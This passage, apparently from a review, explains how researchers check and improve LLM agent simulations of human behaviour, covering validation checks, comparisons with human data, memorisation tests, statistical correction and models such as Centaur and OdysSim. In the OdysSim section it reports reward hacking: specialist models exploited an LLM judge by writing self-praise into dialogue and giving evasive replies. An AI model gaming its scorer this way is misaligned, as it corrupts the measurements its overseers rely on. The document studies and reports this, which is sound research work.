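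DeepSeek would therefore have passed a check on the variety of its moves, as well as checks for repeated sequences or a lack of concessions. Switching models would not have exposed the problem either, because all four model families failed in the same way. In tests with Gemini, changing the randomness of its word choices made no difference.

Holding out may have been sensible, because the authority would settle the matter anyway. Andric tested this with simple scripted agents under the same rules. The rules allowed agreement, since agents that gradually conceded as the deadline approached reached one in 14 of 15 runs, while agents that never conceded first never reached one.

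Language-model agents also reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs when they kept a private notebook with five headings, including their own concessions, the other side's concessions and the open issues. Neither a ready-made summary of the parties' concessions nor general note-taking helped. In most of Ye and colleagues' tests, the format of the game's history made little difference, so memory can decide the outcome in one simulation and be a minor detail in another.

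Andric compared the outcomes with published research on human negotiations, which requires no new participants. US agencies that negotiate rules with the affected parties reach full consensus about a third of the time. If all 15 runs of a simulation end without agreement, the lower 95% confidence limit for the true rate of failure is 15 ÷ (15 + 1.96²), or about 80%. Andric found no comparable human setting in which negotiations always end the same way. The notebook did not make the agents realistic by this standard, because some models then compromised almost every time.

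This screen can identify only extreme results. The scenarios are invented and nobody has run them with people, so a simulation in which half of the negotiations failed would pass whether the true failure rate was 20% or 80%.

### Combining the checks

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a team can learn by using several checks together. It simulates a market of six AI developers, their funders, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. The simulation tests whether scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, come closer to customers' satisfaction when the benchmarks' content is kept private. When language models made the developers', funders' and regulator's decisions, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and grew on three.

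The researchers replaced the language models with fixed rules, and the direction of the change stayed the same on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. They also ran a version with private reporting but unchanged scoring, in which each gap should have been about as likely to grow as to shrink. Each gap grew in 40 to 70% of these runs, whereas the three growing gaps in the main experiment grew in all ten runs. Three runs with each of two other language models gave supporting results.

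However, every version used the same scoring formula, which alone accounted for 93 to 96% of the change in the rule-based runs. Agreement between the versions is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right. When the researchers started the rule-based simulation with a different set of benchmarks, two of the three growing gaps no longer grew. They present the result as a hypothesis to test on real benchmarks, and these checks don't support a stronger claim.

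| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Impossible actions, false claims about recorded facts | Possible actions that people would not take |
| Actions without explanations | Erratic behaviour behind a good story | Wrong reasons for plausible actions |
| Changing one input | No response, or one in the wrong direction | A response of the wrong size |
| Other wordings, seeds and models | Results that depend on arbitrary details | Mistakes that all versions share |
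| Persona adherence score | Refusals, role breaks, replies that do not fit | Caricatures |
| Homogenisation index | Agents becoming more alike | Agents too alike from the start, drift in one direction |
| Agents that do not interact | Conversation that adds nothing | Conversation unlike that of real people |
| Scripted agents and published human results | Outcomes that are almost always the same | Plausible but wrong rates |

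Larooij and Törnberg classify tests of internal consistency as verification, not validation. A simulation that passes every check in the table is consistent, but its estimate of a payment's effect may still be wrong.

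## How can human data test or correct a simulation?

Human data can test whether agents match individual people's answers, match the distribution of answers across a population, reproduce the effects found in past experiments, or predict effects that nobody has published yet. The last test provides the strongest evidence about an untried policy. A small human sample can also correct some errors.

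### Matching individual answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built agents from interviews with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and took part in five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. Each agent received one person's transcript and had to answer as that person.

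People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers compared the agents' accuracy with the participants' consistency. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in the study's first version, agents reproduced survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table divides each accuracy by the participants' consistency, 79.5%.

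| Method | Same answer as the person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent with demographic details only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer scores 75% without any knowledge of the individual, so a ratio of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The interview agents closed half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This is still a large improvement on demographic details, which closed about a twentieth of it.

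The ratio also applies only to survey answers. In the economic games, the interview agents' choices were off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. In the experiments, the agents got the relative sizes of the five effects roughly right but overstated them by a median factor of 5.2. Part of that exaggeration arises because the researchers measured each effect relative to the spread of answers, and the agents' answers varied too little.

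A good match with individuals is enough for tasks such as estimating how participants would have answered a question the survey left out, but not for estimating a policy's effect, because a few errors can distort the effect if they depend on the policy. Suppose 5% of agents wrongly refuse a vaccine in the run without a payment, and 5% wrongly accept it in the run with one. The agents are 95% accurate in both runs, yet their errors add ten percentage points to the payment's apparent benefit. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a similar problem in a demonstration with model-generated labels that were 90% accurate. An estimate based on those labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

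Researchers can also test agents against recorded behaviour. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had three small models predict how real users had replied to a post or news article. In Luxembourgish, training on users' comments made the predicted replies closer to the real ones in length and phrasing but further from them in meaning, so a researcher who scored only style would have chosen the worse model for studying opinions.

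### Matching a population's answers

A simulation that matches the distribution of real answers can describe current opinion, such as how support for a vaccine mandate varies between regions, but it should match better than a much simpler method would. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. On questions withheld from the simulation's training, this share was 4.5% for the simulation, 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographic characteristics, and 5.6% for the national figure. The simulation therefore improved on the simplest method by about one percentage point, which readers could not tell from the 4.5% alone.

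The withheld questions came from survey families that the training had covered. On new questions, the simulation was off by 4.7%, while two Claude models given only a few examples were off by 3.3% and 3.7%. A good match on familiar surveys is therefore limited evidence that a simulation will match unfamiliar ones.

### Reproducing known effects

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests based on 15 studies of people. Four tests compare agents' attitudes with people's, 15 check relationships such as the correlation between two questionnaires, and 11 check whether a change in circumstances affects agents' behaviour as it did people's. For example, people disclose more personal information on a casual-looking website than on a professional-looking one. Twelve models averaged between 50 and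 64 on a scale from 0 to 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. Some configurations scored above 95 on some behaviour tests when the prompt told agents to weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits with limited attention.

These high scores are not necessarily a sign of realism. For the behaviour tests, Li and colleagues divide the rate of the behaviour in one condition by its rate in the other to get a ratio r, which is above 1 if the effect has the right direction:

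score = 50 × r, if r ≤ 1

score = 50 + 50 × (ln r ÷ ln 100), if r > 1, with a maximum of 100

A simulation that shows no effect has a ratio of 1 and scores 50. If 70% of agents disclose information on the casual website and 50% on the professional one, the ratio is 1.4 and the score is 54. A score above 95 requires a ratio above 63, for instance 64% on one website and 1% on the other. The formula does not include the size of the effect in people, so a simulation that exaggerates the effect can get a near-perfect score.

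A simulation can also look much more accurate than it is if researchers test many configurations and report only the best one. Twelve models, four ways of writing personas and two prompting methods make 96 combinations. If each independently had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the probability that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or about 99%.

Researchers can choose a simulation's configuration using one set of human experiments and test it on another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a careful version of this approach. The researcher lists every variant of a game, such as all combinations of group size and stakes, and collects human data on a random selection of them. The researcher uses part of these data to choose the prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole list, even if the model has memorised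 some variants, but not to games outside it.

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) added components to their agents until the agents reproduced known findings, then used the same agents to predict the results of new experiments.

The first experiment concerned people who pay to punish someone else's selfishness. A bystander sees a player keep all of a $10 endowment and can spend $2 to take $6 from that player. People later entrust more money to bystanders who punished, and these bystanders do return more. The simplest agents, which ran on GPT-4o, punished every time. Adding personas produced some variation, but agents did not trust punishers more until the prompt also included a question about what kind of person their partner was.

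These improved agents reproduced only three of six findings from a second experiment, in which players contributed to a common fund and could gossip about each other or vote to exclude someone. Asking the agents to consider the best strategy for their long-term earnings raised the number to five, but asking them about their emotions did not help.

In the second stage, the agents predicted that 64.8% of bystanders would punish in public and 48.9% in private. They also predicted that discussions before each round would increase contributions to the common fund. Cross and colleagues have not tested either prediction on people.

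The first stage is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the researchers kept adding components until the agents gave the right answers, which is another way of choosing a configuration after seeing the results. They also checked the direction and statistical significance of each effect, but not its size. Agents gave punishers 9 percentage points more of their money than they gave other bystanders, compared with 16 points for people, and the agents' amounts varied only about a third as much as people's. However, the findings of the first experiment still held after the researchers added a question about strategy for the second. The predictions are also specific enough for a human experiment to refute them.

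### Has the model memorised the result?

Cross and colleagues simulated experiments published in 2014 and 2016, so GPT-4o's training data may include reports of them. A model that repeats a published result will pass a test based on that result, but may fail on a policy that has no published result. Asking the model whether it recognises an experiment is a poor way to detect this, because it may recognise an experiment without using the result.

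A better test changes the experiment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this with SILICA, a benchmark of five types of game with known human results, and tests 12 models that anyone can download. One variant keeps the payoffs but changes the story and the names of the actions. A second also changes the numbers. A third changes the payoffs so that the behaviour reported in the literature is no longer advantageous.

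In the standard ultimatum game, people often reject offers below about a third of the total, even though rejecting leaves them with nothing. In SILICA's third variant, the players split 100 points and a player who rejects an offer gets 40, so someone trying to get the most points should reject 37 and accept 45. A player who repeats the published human pattern would accept both, since both are more than a third of the total.

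At first, the test could not distinguish these players for most models, because the same model made the offers and responded to them, and seven of nine models never offered between 30 and 40 points. Bin Tareaf therefore had every model respond to a fixed list of offers from 10 to 50 points, in both the standard game and the variant. The table shows the change in the threshold below which each model rejected offers.

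| Rejection threshold in the variant | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs require | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared only in the variant, at 30 points | 1 |
| No threshold | 3 |

Qwen3-32B, in the fifth row, is the clearest case of memorisation. It rejected offers of 30 and below but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have paid 40. It also seemed to repeat a memorised pattern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where people often betray each other in the last round. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation always paid more, Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds but still betrayed its partner in 32% of final rounds.

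Memorisation does not explain everything, because many models failed to reproduce results that textbooks describe. When people contribute to a common fund over several rounds, they typically start at about half of their money and then give less and less. Eight of 11 models started near half, but none ended near the human level, and seven ended higher than they had started. In four of nine models, allowing players to punish each other reduced final contributions, whereas it raises them in people. (The same kind of experiment worked well in REFLEX, which used other models.)

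R1-Distill, the only model whose threshold moved to the right place, was also the only one trained for reasoning. Most leading models now have such training and may do better on this test. But a model that follows the payoffs doesn't necessarily behave like a person, who might turn down 45 points because the offer seems unfair. Bin Tareaf did not run the variant with people. The models were also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the human results came mostly from Western university participants.

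SILICA grades claims in three tiers. An exploratory claim holds in at least one model. A robust claim also holds in at least three model families when the prompt changes, and is not reversed when the payoffs change. A transferable claim must also match the size of the human result and show signs of the same mechanism. The only robust finding was that agents that have to agree on a name will settle on one, and no finding was transferable.

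### Predicting unpublished effects

Researchers can test a simulation against experiments whose results were unpublished when the model's training ended, so the model cannot have memorised them. If they also record the predictions before the human results arrive, they cannot adjust the prompts to fit. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of 53 comparisons between people and language models found only one that tested predictions on new scenarios. In that study, by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), the correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.85 across 70 preregistered survey experiments, though the models overestimated the effects on average.

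This result supports using a model to rank similar interventions, such as several versions of a vaccine announcement, by how much they change people's survey answers. It is much weaker evidence for a simulation in which agents talk to each other for 26 weeks, because participants in survey experiments answer alone and immediately. A comparable test of a vaccine simulation would record the predicted effect of a payment before running a trial of that payment in several towns.

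When a simulation fails to predict the result of a human experiment, the error may be in the experiment, because many published effects in psychology come from small samples and do not replicate. It is therefore safer to test a simulation against a large set of experiments than against a single famous one.

### Why a matching total does not prove the mechanism

Different mechanisms can produce the same outcome, which modellers call equifinality. The agent in the earlier Bass example had a 7% chance of adopting a product in a year, with an advertising strength of 0.01. It would have the same chance if its neighbours had no influence and the advertising strength were 0.07. Data on that year's adoption cannot show which version is right. But a policy of doubling the advertising would raise the probability to about 8% in the first version and 14% in the second.

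Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, note that a barometer reading helps predict the weather but does not cause it. They accept that prediction can be enough when researchers can check the outcome. They argue that a simulation of an untried intervention needs a plausible account of how the outcome comes about, and that one that merely reproduces the outcome cannot be used. This goes slightly too far, since a simulation that had correctly predicted many unpublished effects would deserve some trust in its prediction of another effect of the same kind, even if its workings were unclear. However, such a record is rare, and it becomes less relevant the more a policy differs from those already tested.

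SILICA's naming game shows that a simulation can reach the same outcome as people through a different mechanism. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 each choose one of ten names and learn whether they match. Human groups always settle on a shared name eventually, by trial and error. The agents also settled on one in ten of 12 models, but in five models every one of the first 20 pairs already matched, always on the first name in the list.

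The agents did some negotiating, although Bin Tareaf first concluded that they did none. Giving every agent the names in the same order had hidden it. When a later test gave each agent a different order, the five models still settled on one name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement. This was still far faster than a classical simulation of the process, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. The agents evidently shared a preference for a particular name from the start.

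The difference may matter when someone tries to change an established name. In human groups, a committed minority succeeds once it makes up 21 to 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold for seven models, and it was 20% for two and at least 30% for five. A health ministry that used such agents to estimate how many volunteers it needed to change a local habit could recruit too many or too few, even though the agents had formed habits as reliably as people do.

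Researchers can narrow down the possible mechanisms by testing several interventions that affect different parts of the process. In the Bass example, they could change advertising in one town and contact between neighbours in another. Comparing agents' stated reasons with people's, as the sunscreen study did, can also help.

### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

Suppose a town wants to know how many residents support a vaccine mandate. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, 68% do. The town also surveys 400 residents, of whom 55% support the mandate, and creates an agent for each of them. Of these 400 agents, 66% support it, so the agents overstate support by 11 points. Subtracting 11 from 68 gives a corrected estimate of 57%:

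corrected estimate = average of all agents + (average of surveyed people − average of their agents)

The estimate is higher than the survey's 55% because the agents for the surveyed residents were slightly less supportive than the agents for the whole town (66% compared with 68%). This suggests the survey happened to include slightly too few supporters.

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the method to studies that combine people with language models. It treats people as the gold standard and the models' answers as potentially useful extra information.

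Whether the correction improves precision depends on how well the agents predict individuals. With N agents and n surveyed people, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

Var(agents' answers) ÷ N + Var(person's answer − agent's answer) ÷ n

In the example, the survey alone has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If 80 of the 400 people disagree with their agents, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is as precise as a survey of about 500 people. If 160 disagree, the standard error rises to 3.1 points, and the town would get a more precise estimate from the survey alone.

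*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the agents a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = average of surveyed people + λ × (average of all agents − average of surveyed people's agents)

Setting λ = 1 gives the same 57% as before, and λ = 0 gives the survey's 55%. The method chooses λ from the data, so agents that predict human answers poorly have little influence.

Combining simulated answers with human ones has so far made estimates only slightly more precise. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the resulting estimates were at most as precise as estimates from 11,275 human decisions alone. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys. For estimates of averages, the best language models improved precision by as much as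 adding 2.6 to 2.8% more respondents would have. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers did better, with gains equivalent to about 7 to 12% more respondents. Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

The correction works only if the surveyed people and the agents represent the same population. If residents who distrust the ministry do not answer the survey, the corrected estimate will still be wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* also notes that the correction is itself an estimate and can be wrong in any one sample. A researcher who has surveyed enough people to estimate the correction reliably may no longer need the agents.

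The surveyed people must also answer the same question as the agents. The town's survey measured support for a mandate, so it cannot correct a simulated estimate of how many people would obey one. It also cannot correct the simulated effect of a policy that the surveyed people have not experienced. Suppose a planned information campaign raises support among the agents from 68% to 75%. Correcting both figures by subtracting 11 points gives 57% and 64%, so the simulated effect is still seven points, even if the agents are too easily persuaded. To correct the effect, the town would need to run a small field trial, showing the campaign to some residents but not others.

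Correction is even harder when agents talk to each other, because the standard method treats each answer as independent and these agents influence one another's answers. A survey of 400 people questioned separately does not show how they would have influenced one another. To correct the result of a whole run, researchers would need data from many human groups that had interacted under the same conditions, with and without the policy.

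## Can better agents remove the errors?

Many researchers try to improve a simulation's agents instead of correcting its results. They write better prompts, choose or train a different model, or leave the model fewer decisions to make.

### Better prompts

A more detailed persona leaves fewer details for the model to make up. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a short list of traits describes many possible people. Two runs that begin with "52, warehouse worker, distrusts the health ministry" may produce one person with a car and another without, and in their view neither is a mistake. They advise adding each new trait to the prompt before asking anything else. In a policy simulation, the researcher could have the model generate details such as car ownership and savings before introducing a payment,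 then use the same details in both runs so that the payment can't change them. This takes little extra work, but a model that writes the details can still skew the whole population, as it did when simulated voters chose the Democrats in every state.

Personas also predict people's behaviour less well than one might expect. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which personas explained less than 10% of the variation in people's annotations. Binz and colleagues found that personal details did not help models predict individuals' behaviour, even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect it.

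Instructions to be selfish or stubborn are meant to make agents less agreeable. In the repeated games, however, a selfish persona did not bring aligned models up to the level of their base models, and strong prompts can turn agents into caricatures. Taillandier and colleagues describe a further dilemma, in which a prompt that prescribes behaviour closely turns the simulation into a script, while a loose one lets the agents drift. If a researcher tells 45% of the agents to refuse the vaccine stubbornly, the simulation will start with the right refusal rate, but the number who later accept $50 will depend on how the model interprets "stubbornly".

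### Base models

A base model avoids alignment-induced bias, but it can still invent facts and reproduce any skew in its training text. It is also awkward to use in a simulation that needs thousands of answers, because it may rarely give a usable one unless the prompt tightly constrains the format. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt with an unfinished line of computer-readable text, which the model completed with a decision. When they tried looser endings, the probability that base models assigned to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

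Base versions are also hard to get, both for commercial systems and for some openly available ones. Binz and colleagues note that the latest generations of Qwen, an open family, have no base models in the larger sizes. The most human-like model in their tests was the older Qwen2.5 72B. Researchers who want a base model therefore often have to use a smaller or older one.

Kang and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of seven open models on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems. The base models assigned people's actual replies about the same probability as their own replies, whereas the aligned models assigned people's replies a much lower probability than their own. But the base models' replies were sometimes off topic, and in long conversations they could stop reflecting what the person wanted.

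Their remedy is a tandem model, in which the base model writes several replies and an aligned model picks one without rewriting it. This combination had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments.

In a policy simulation, having an aligned model choose among a base model's replies could bring the bias back. Suppose the base model refuses a vaccine in 45% of its replies, and the aligned model always picks an acceptance if there is one. With eight replies, the agent would refuse only when all of them are refusals, which happens about 0.2% of the time (0.45⁸). It would be safer for the aligned model to reject only replies that are off topic or contradict the persona. The researcher could then check whether selection changes the refusal rate.

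Some open models also exist in versions with the refusals removed. Using these versions would keep agents from dropping out of a questionnaire, but would not by itself make them less agreeable. They will also answer requests that the developers had good reason to block.

### Centaur: training on choices in experiments

Further training can also make a model more like people, if it uses records of what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, created a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, options and results, and trained the model only to predict the participant's choices. The training left Llama's own parameters unchanged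 and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. It took about five days on one processor.

Error is the average of −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability the model assigned to the participant's actual choice. An error of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.58 to 56%. Psychologists designed each of the specialised models in the table for a particular kind of task.

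| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on further tasks it had not seen. It again predicted people better than before the training, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This gain is about twice the average loss they measured from ordinary alignment training, though the two were measured on different sets of tasks.

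One criticism is that Centaur may take shortcuts, such as predicting the next choice from the pattern of earlier ones while ignoring the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a model requires examining its training data carefully. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested for this shortcut in 14 smaller models they had trained on the same data. When they replaced the content of the options and results with placeholders but kept the earlier choices, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance. The earlier choices alone therefore cannot explain the models' success.

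Their other results show how much the benefit of training depends on familiar tasks. All 14 trained models predicted the behavior of new participants in the Psych-101 experiments better than the best untrained model, Qwen3 14B. Only three of them beat it on 18 experiments from outside the collection. A simulation of a vaccine payment in a town of talking agents is much less like Psych-101 than those 18 experiments were.

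*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling thought. This matters for psychology, but a policymaker could accept it if the behaviour were right. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) concede this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, then show that the behaviour is often wrong when Centaur runs on its own.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than producing a whole series of choices. Suppose a commuter drives to work for 50 days, then takes the bus for 50 days after the city introduces a congestion charge. A model that always predicts "the same as yesterday" is right on 98 of the 99 days after the first. If the same model simulates the commuter from the first day, the simulated commuter drives on all 100 days and the charge has no effect.

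Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a similar task. One of two options paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. Centaur predicted the choices in the test data better than the aligned version of Llama 3.1 70B did. But when choosing on its own, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all, while Llama adapted more realistically. The test data came from a simple learning formula instead of people, which limits the comparison.

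A second task used human data and is closer to a policy experiment. Participants with six choices left explore uncertain options more than participants with one left, since they have time to use what they learn. Centaur failed to reproduce this effect, although the experiment was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur performed much like people on the same task, with an average reward of 54.1 compared with 52.8 for people, and that its exploration looked similar. The findings may differ partly because of what was measured, since an average can match while the difference between the two conditions does not.

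### Training on survey answers

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained base models to predict how a whole group answers a question. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions from US surveys and about 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with its answers. A pair might record how people in the South judged a woman's chances of losing a promotion to a less qualified man.

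The training minimises the following quantity for each question and group:

Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) ÷ q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of people who gave answer a, and q(a) is the model's probability for it. The penalty is large when the model nearly rules out an answer that many people gave. If 45% of a group refuse a vaccine, a model that predicts 35% has a penalty of 0.02, while one that predicts 5% has a penalty of 0.69. Such training directly discourages homogenisation, because a model that gives everyone the majority's answer has a large penalty.

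The researchers tested the models on new topics and on a survey from a different institution. They measured how far the models' answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones, so confusing "very likely" with "somewhat likely" counts for less than confusing it with "very unlikely". Training reduced this distance for Llama 3 70B from 0.138 to 0.094 on the new topics and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the other survey. An even spread over the answers would score 0.178 and 0.208, respectively. The best possible score is about 0.03, which a fresh sample of the same people would get, so training closed between 40 and 50% of the gap. A smaller model improved about as much for age groups missing from its training as for those it had seen. Suh and colleagues estimate that even 25 times as much data would leave the distance for one of their models at 0.07.

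These models predict answers to each question separately, so agents built from them can lose the correlations between answers. Suppose 45% of a town distrust the ministry, 45% refuse the vaccine, and these are mostly the same people. A program that draws each agent's two answers separately would get both percentages right, but only about 20% of the agents would do both. A simulated information campaign about the ministry would then reach many agents who refuse for reasons other than distrust.

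### OdysSim: training on conversations

Agents in a simulation have to talk as well as make choices. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 public datasets into 21.4 million interactions, including online discussions, role-play and psychology experiments. When a conversation had no description of the speakers, a model wrote one using only the first 60% of the exchange, so that the description could not reveal the ending.

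They first trained a base model with 8 billion parameters to continue these interactions. They then used reinforcement learning to create a separate specialist for each of 23 tests, and trained the first model on the specialists' best replies. The model's average score rose from 26.9 for the base model to 41.1 after the first stage and 64.6 at the end. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which are presumably far larger, averaged between 64.8 and 65.5.

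The gains were uneven. On a test of imitating a chatbot's users, OdysSim scored 90.1, compared with 46.0 for the ordinary aligned model of the same size. On SocSci210, which uses people's responses in social-science studies, it scored 75.1, compared with 73.6 for that model and 78.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This test had at most 100 questions, so a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance. OdysSim was also trained on some data from most of the tests, though not on the same questions.

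In a better test of generalisation, OdysSim played customers of shops and airlines, a setting absent from its training. Its reactions to the company's AI assistant scored 93.2 for similarity to real people's reactions, close to the 93.5 for real people compared with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still slightly ahead of OdysSim on the overall score, which also covers how often the assistant succeeds with each customer.

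Training for realism can go wrong in much the same way as training for helpfulness. For some tests, a language model judged the replies, and OdysSim's specialist models learned to exploit its scoring. In one social role-play, agents wrote into the dialogue that their relationship deserved a perfect score. Where the judge subtracted points for mistakes, they shifted to replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little to criticise. Zhou and colleagues used a detector and a penalty to reduce the self-praise from 20–25% of cases to almost none, and largely fixed the evasive replies by changing the scoring. They also warn that their data overrepresent English-language and Western sources, and that simulating average behaviour better does not mean doing so for any particular population.

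The first stage of training worked about as well starting from an aligned model as from a base model, which suggests that enough human data can undo much of alignment's effect on how a model writes. This part of the result is encouraging for researchers who cannot get a base model.

### Do better answers give better estimates of policy effects?

None of these three projects tested the effect of a policy on a population of interacting agents. More accurate answers can make an estimate of that effect worse. Suppose a payment cuts refusal in a town from 45% to 38%, while simulated agents that are too agreeable go from 35% to 28%. Both simulated rates are ten points too low, so the estimated effect of seven points is correct. A researcher then trains the model on a survey from before the payment, and the agents' refusal rate without the payment rises to the correct 45%. Their rate with the payment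 might improve less, from 28% to 32%, because nobody in the survey had been offered money. Both rates are now more accurate, but the estimated effect is 13 points instead of seven.

Centaur does not respond to the number of choices left, which shows that this gap between answers and effects is a practical problem. In Li and Ji's climate study, too, the countries with the most accurate answers did not reliably have the most accurate effects. Training on experiments that record what people did with and without many different policies might help, but such data are much scarcer than survey data.

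### Hybrid models

Taillandier and colleagues recommend giving the language model less to do. In a hybrid model, ordinary code keeps track of money, space and rules, and the language model makes only limited decisions. They sketch an example, which nobody has yet built, in which farmers decide how much to irrigate during a drought. The code calculates the soil's moisture and stores each farmer's debts and past harvests. A small language model scores three things from 0 to 1: the farmer's attitude to irrigating (A), the pressure from neighbours (N) and the farmer's confidence in being able to do it (C). The code then combines them:

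intention = w₁A + w₂N + w₃C

The weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the intention is 0.68. If the crop needs 100 cubic metres of water, the farmer tries to pump 68, but gets only 40 if that is all the pond holds.

This design prevents impossible actions, such as pumping from a pond that the model has invented. It also helps prevent memory errors, because the program stores a farmer's debts as a number that cannot change when it retrieves a different set of memories. The language model can still give unrealistic scores. The weights and the step that converts intentions into water use are also assumptions, and Taillandier and colleagues say researchers would need to check them against metered water use.

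The code can introduce its own error. In the sketch, it also stops farmers from pumping more than the law allows, so a simulated ban on irrigation would get full compliance whatever the farmers decided. If the purpose is to find out whether farmers would obey, the code should enforce only physical limits and let farmers break the law at the risk of a fine.

Another version uses the language model only in advance, to write fixed rules that the simulation then follows. This makes thousands of runs affordable, but the agents can no longer respond to an unexpected message. In REFLEX, GLM-5.3's fixed rules did far better than its agents, though it had full information about the simulated worlds when it wrote them.

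The exactness of the code makes hybrid models especially prone to physics washing. An evacuation simulation might reproduce every street and the capacity of every junction, while an untested prompt determines when residents panic. A simulated market might account for every cent while its traders bid in ways that no real trader would. Taillandier and colleagues think the risk is greatest in mixed teams, where a hydrologist who has checked the simulated river against real measurements may assume that the simulated farmers are equally reliable. They advise testing the agents' behaviour against human data before connecting it to the environment. Once the two are connected, the farmers should respond to a severe drought, and a small change to the prompt should not make the river run dry.

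### Will stronger general models solve the problem?

The best case for waiting for better models comes from Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* They tested 85 small base models trained with different amounts of computing power. More computing power steadily reduced errors in predicting answers to the World Values Survey, choices in Psych-101 and changes in the lives of Americans over several decades. It explained 85–97% of the differences between models. After adding 35 larger base models, they estimated that about 40 times more computing power would raise accuracy on one learning task from 72% to 90%.

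Some of their projections are harder to believe. In one, the error for Myanmar, the highest of any country in their survey data, could approach zero with 83 times more computing power. This projection extends a straight line that would soon fall below zero, which is impossible for this measure, so progress must slow at some point.

They also expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the Psych-101 tasks. Scale did not bring models closer to matching people's aversion to risk, which matters for simulating tax evasion or fear of side effects. Raising accuracy on the American life histories from 65% to 70% would take over 1,000 times more computing power. General ability also helps models simulate some populations more than others. It explained 60% of the differences in how well models simulated Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis.

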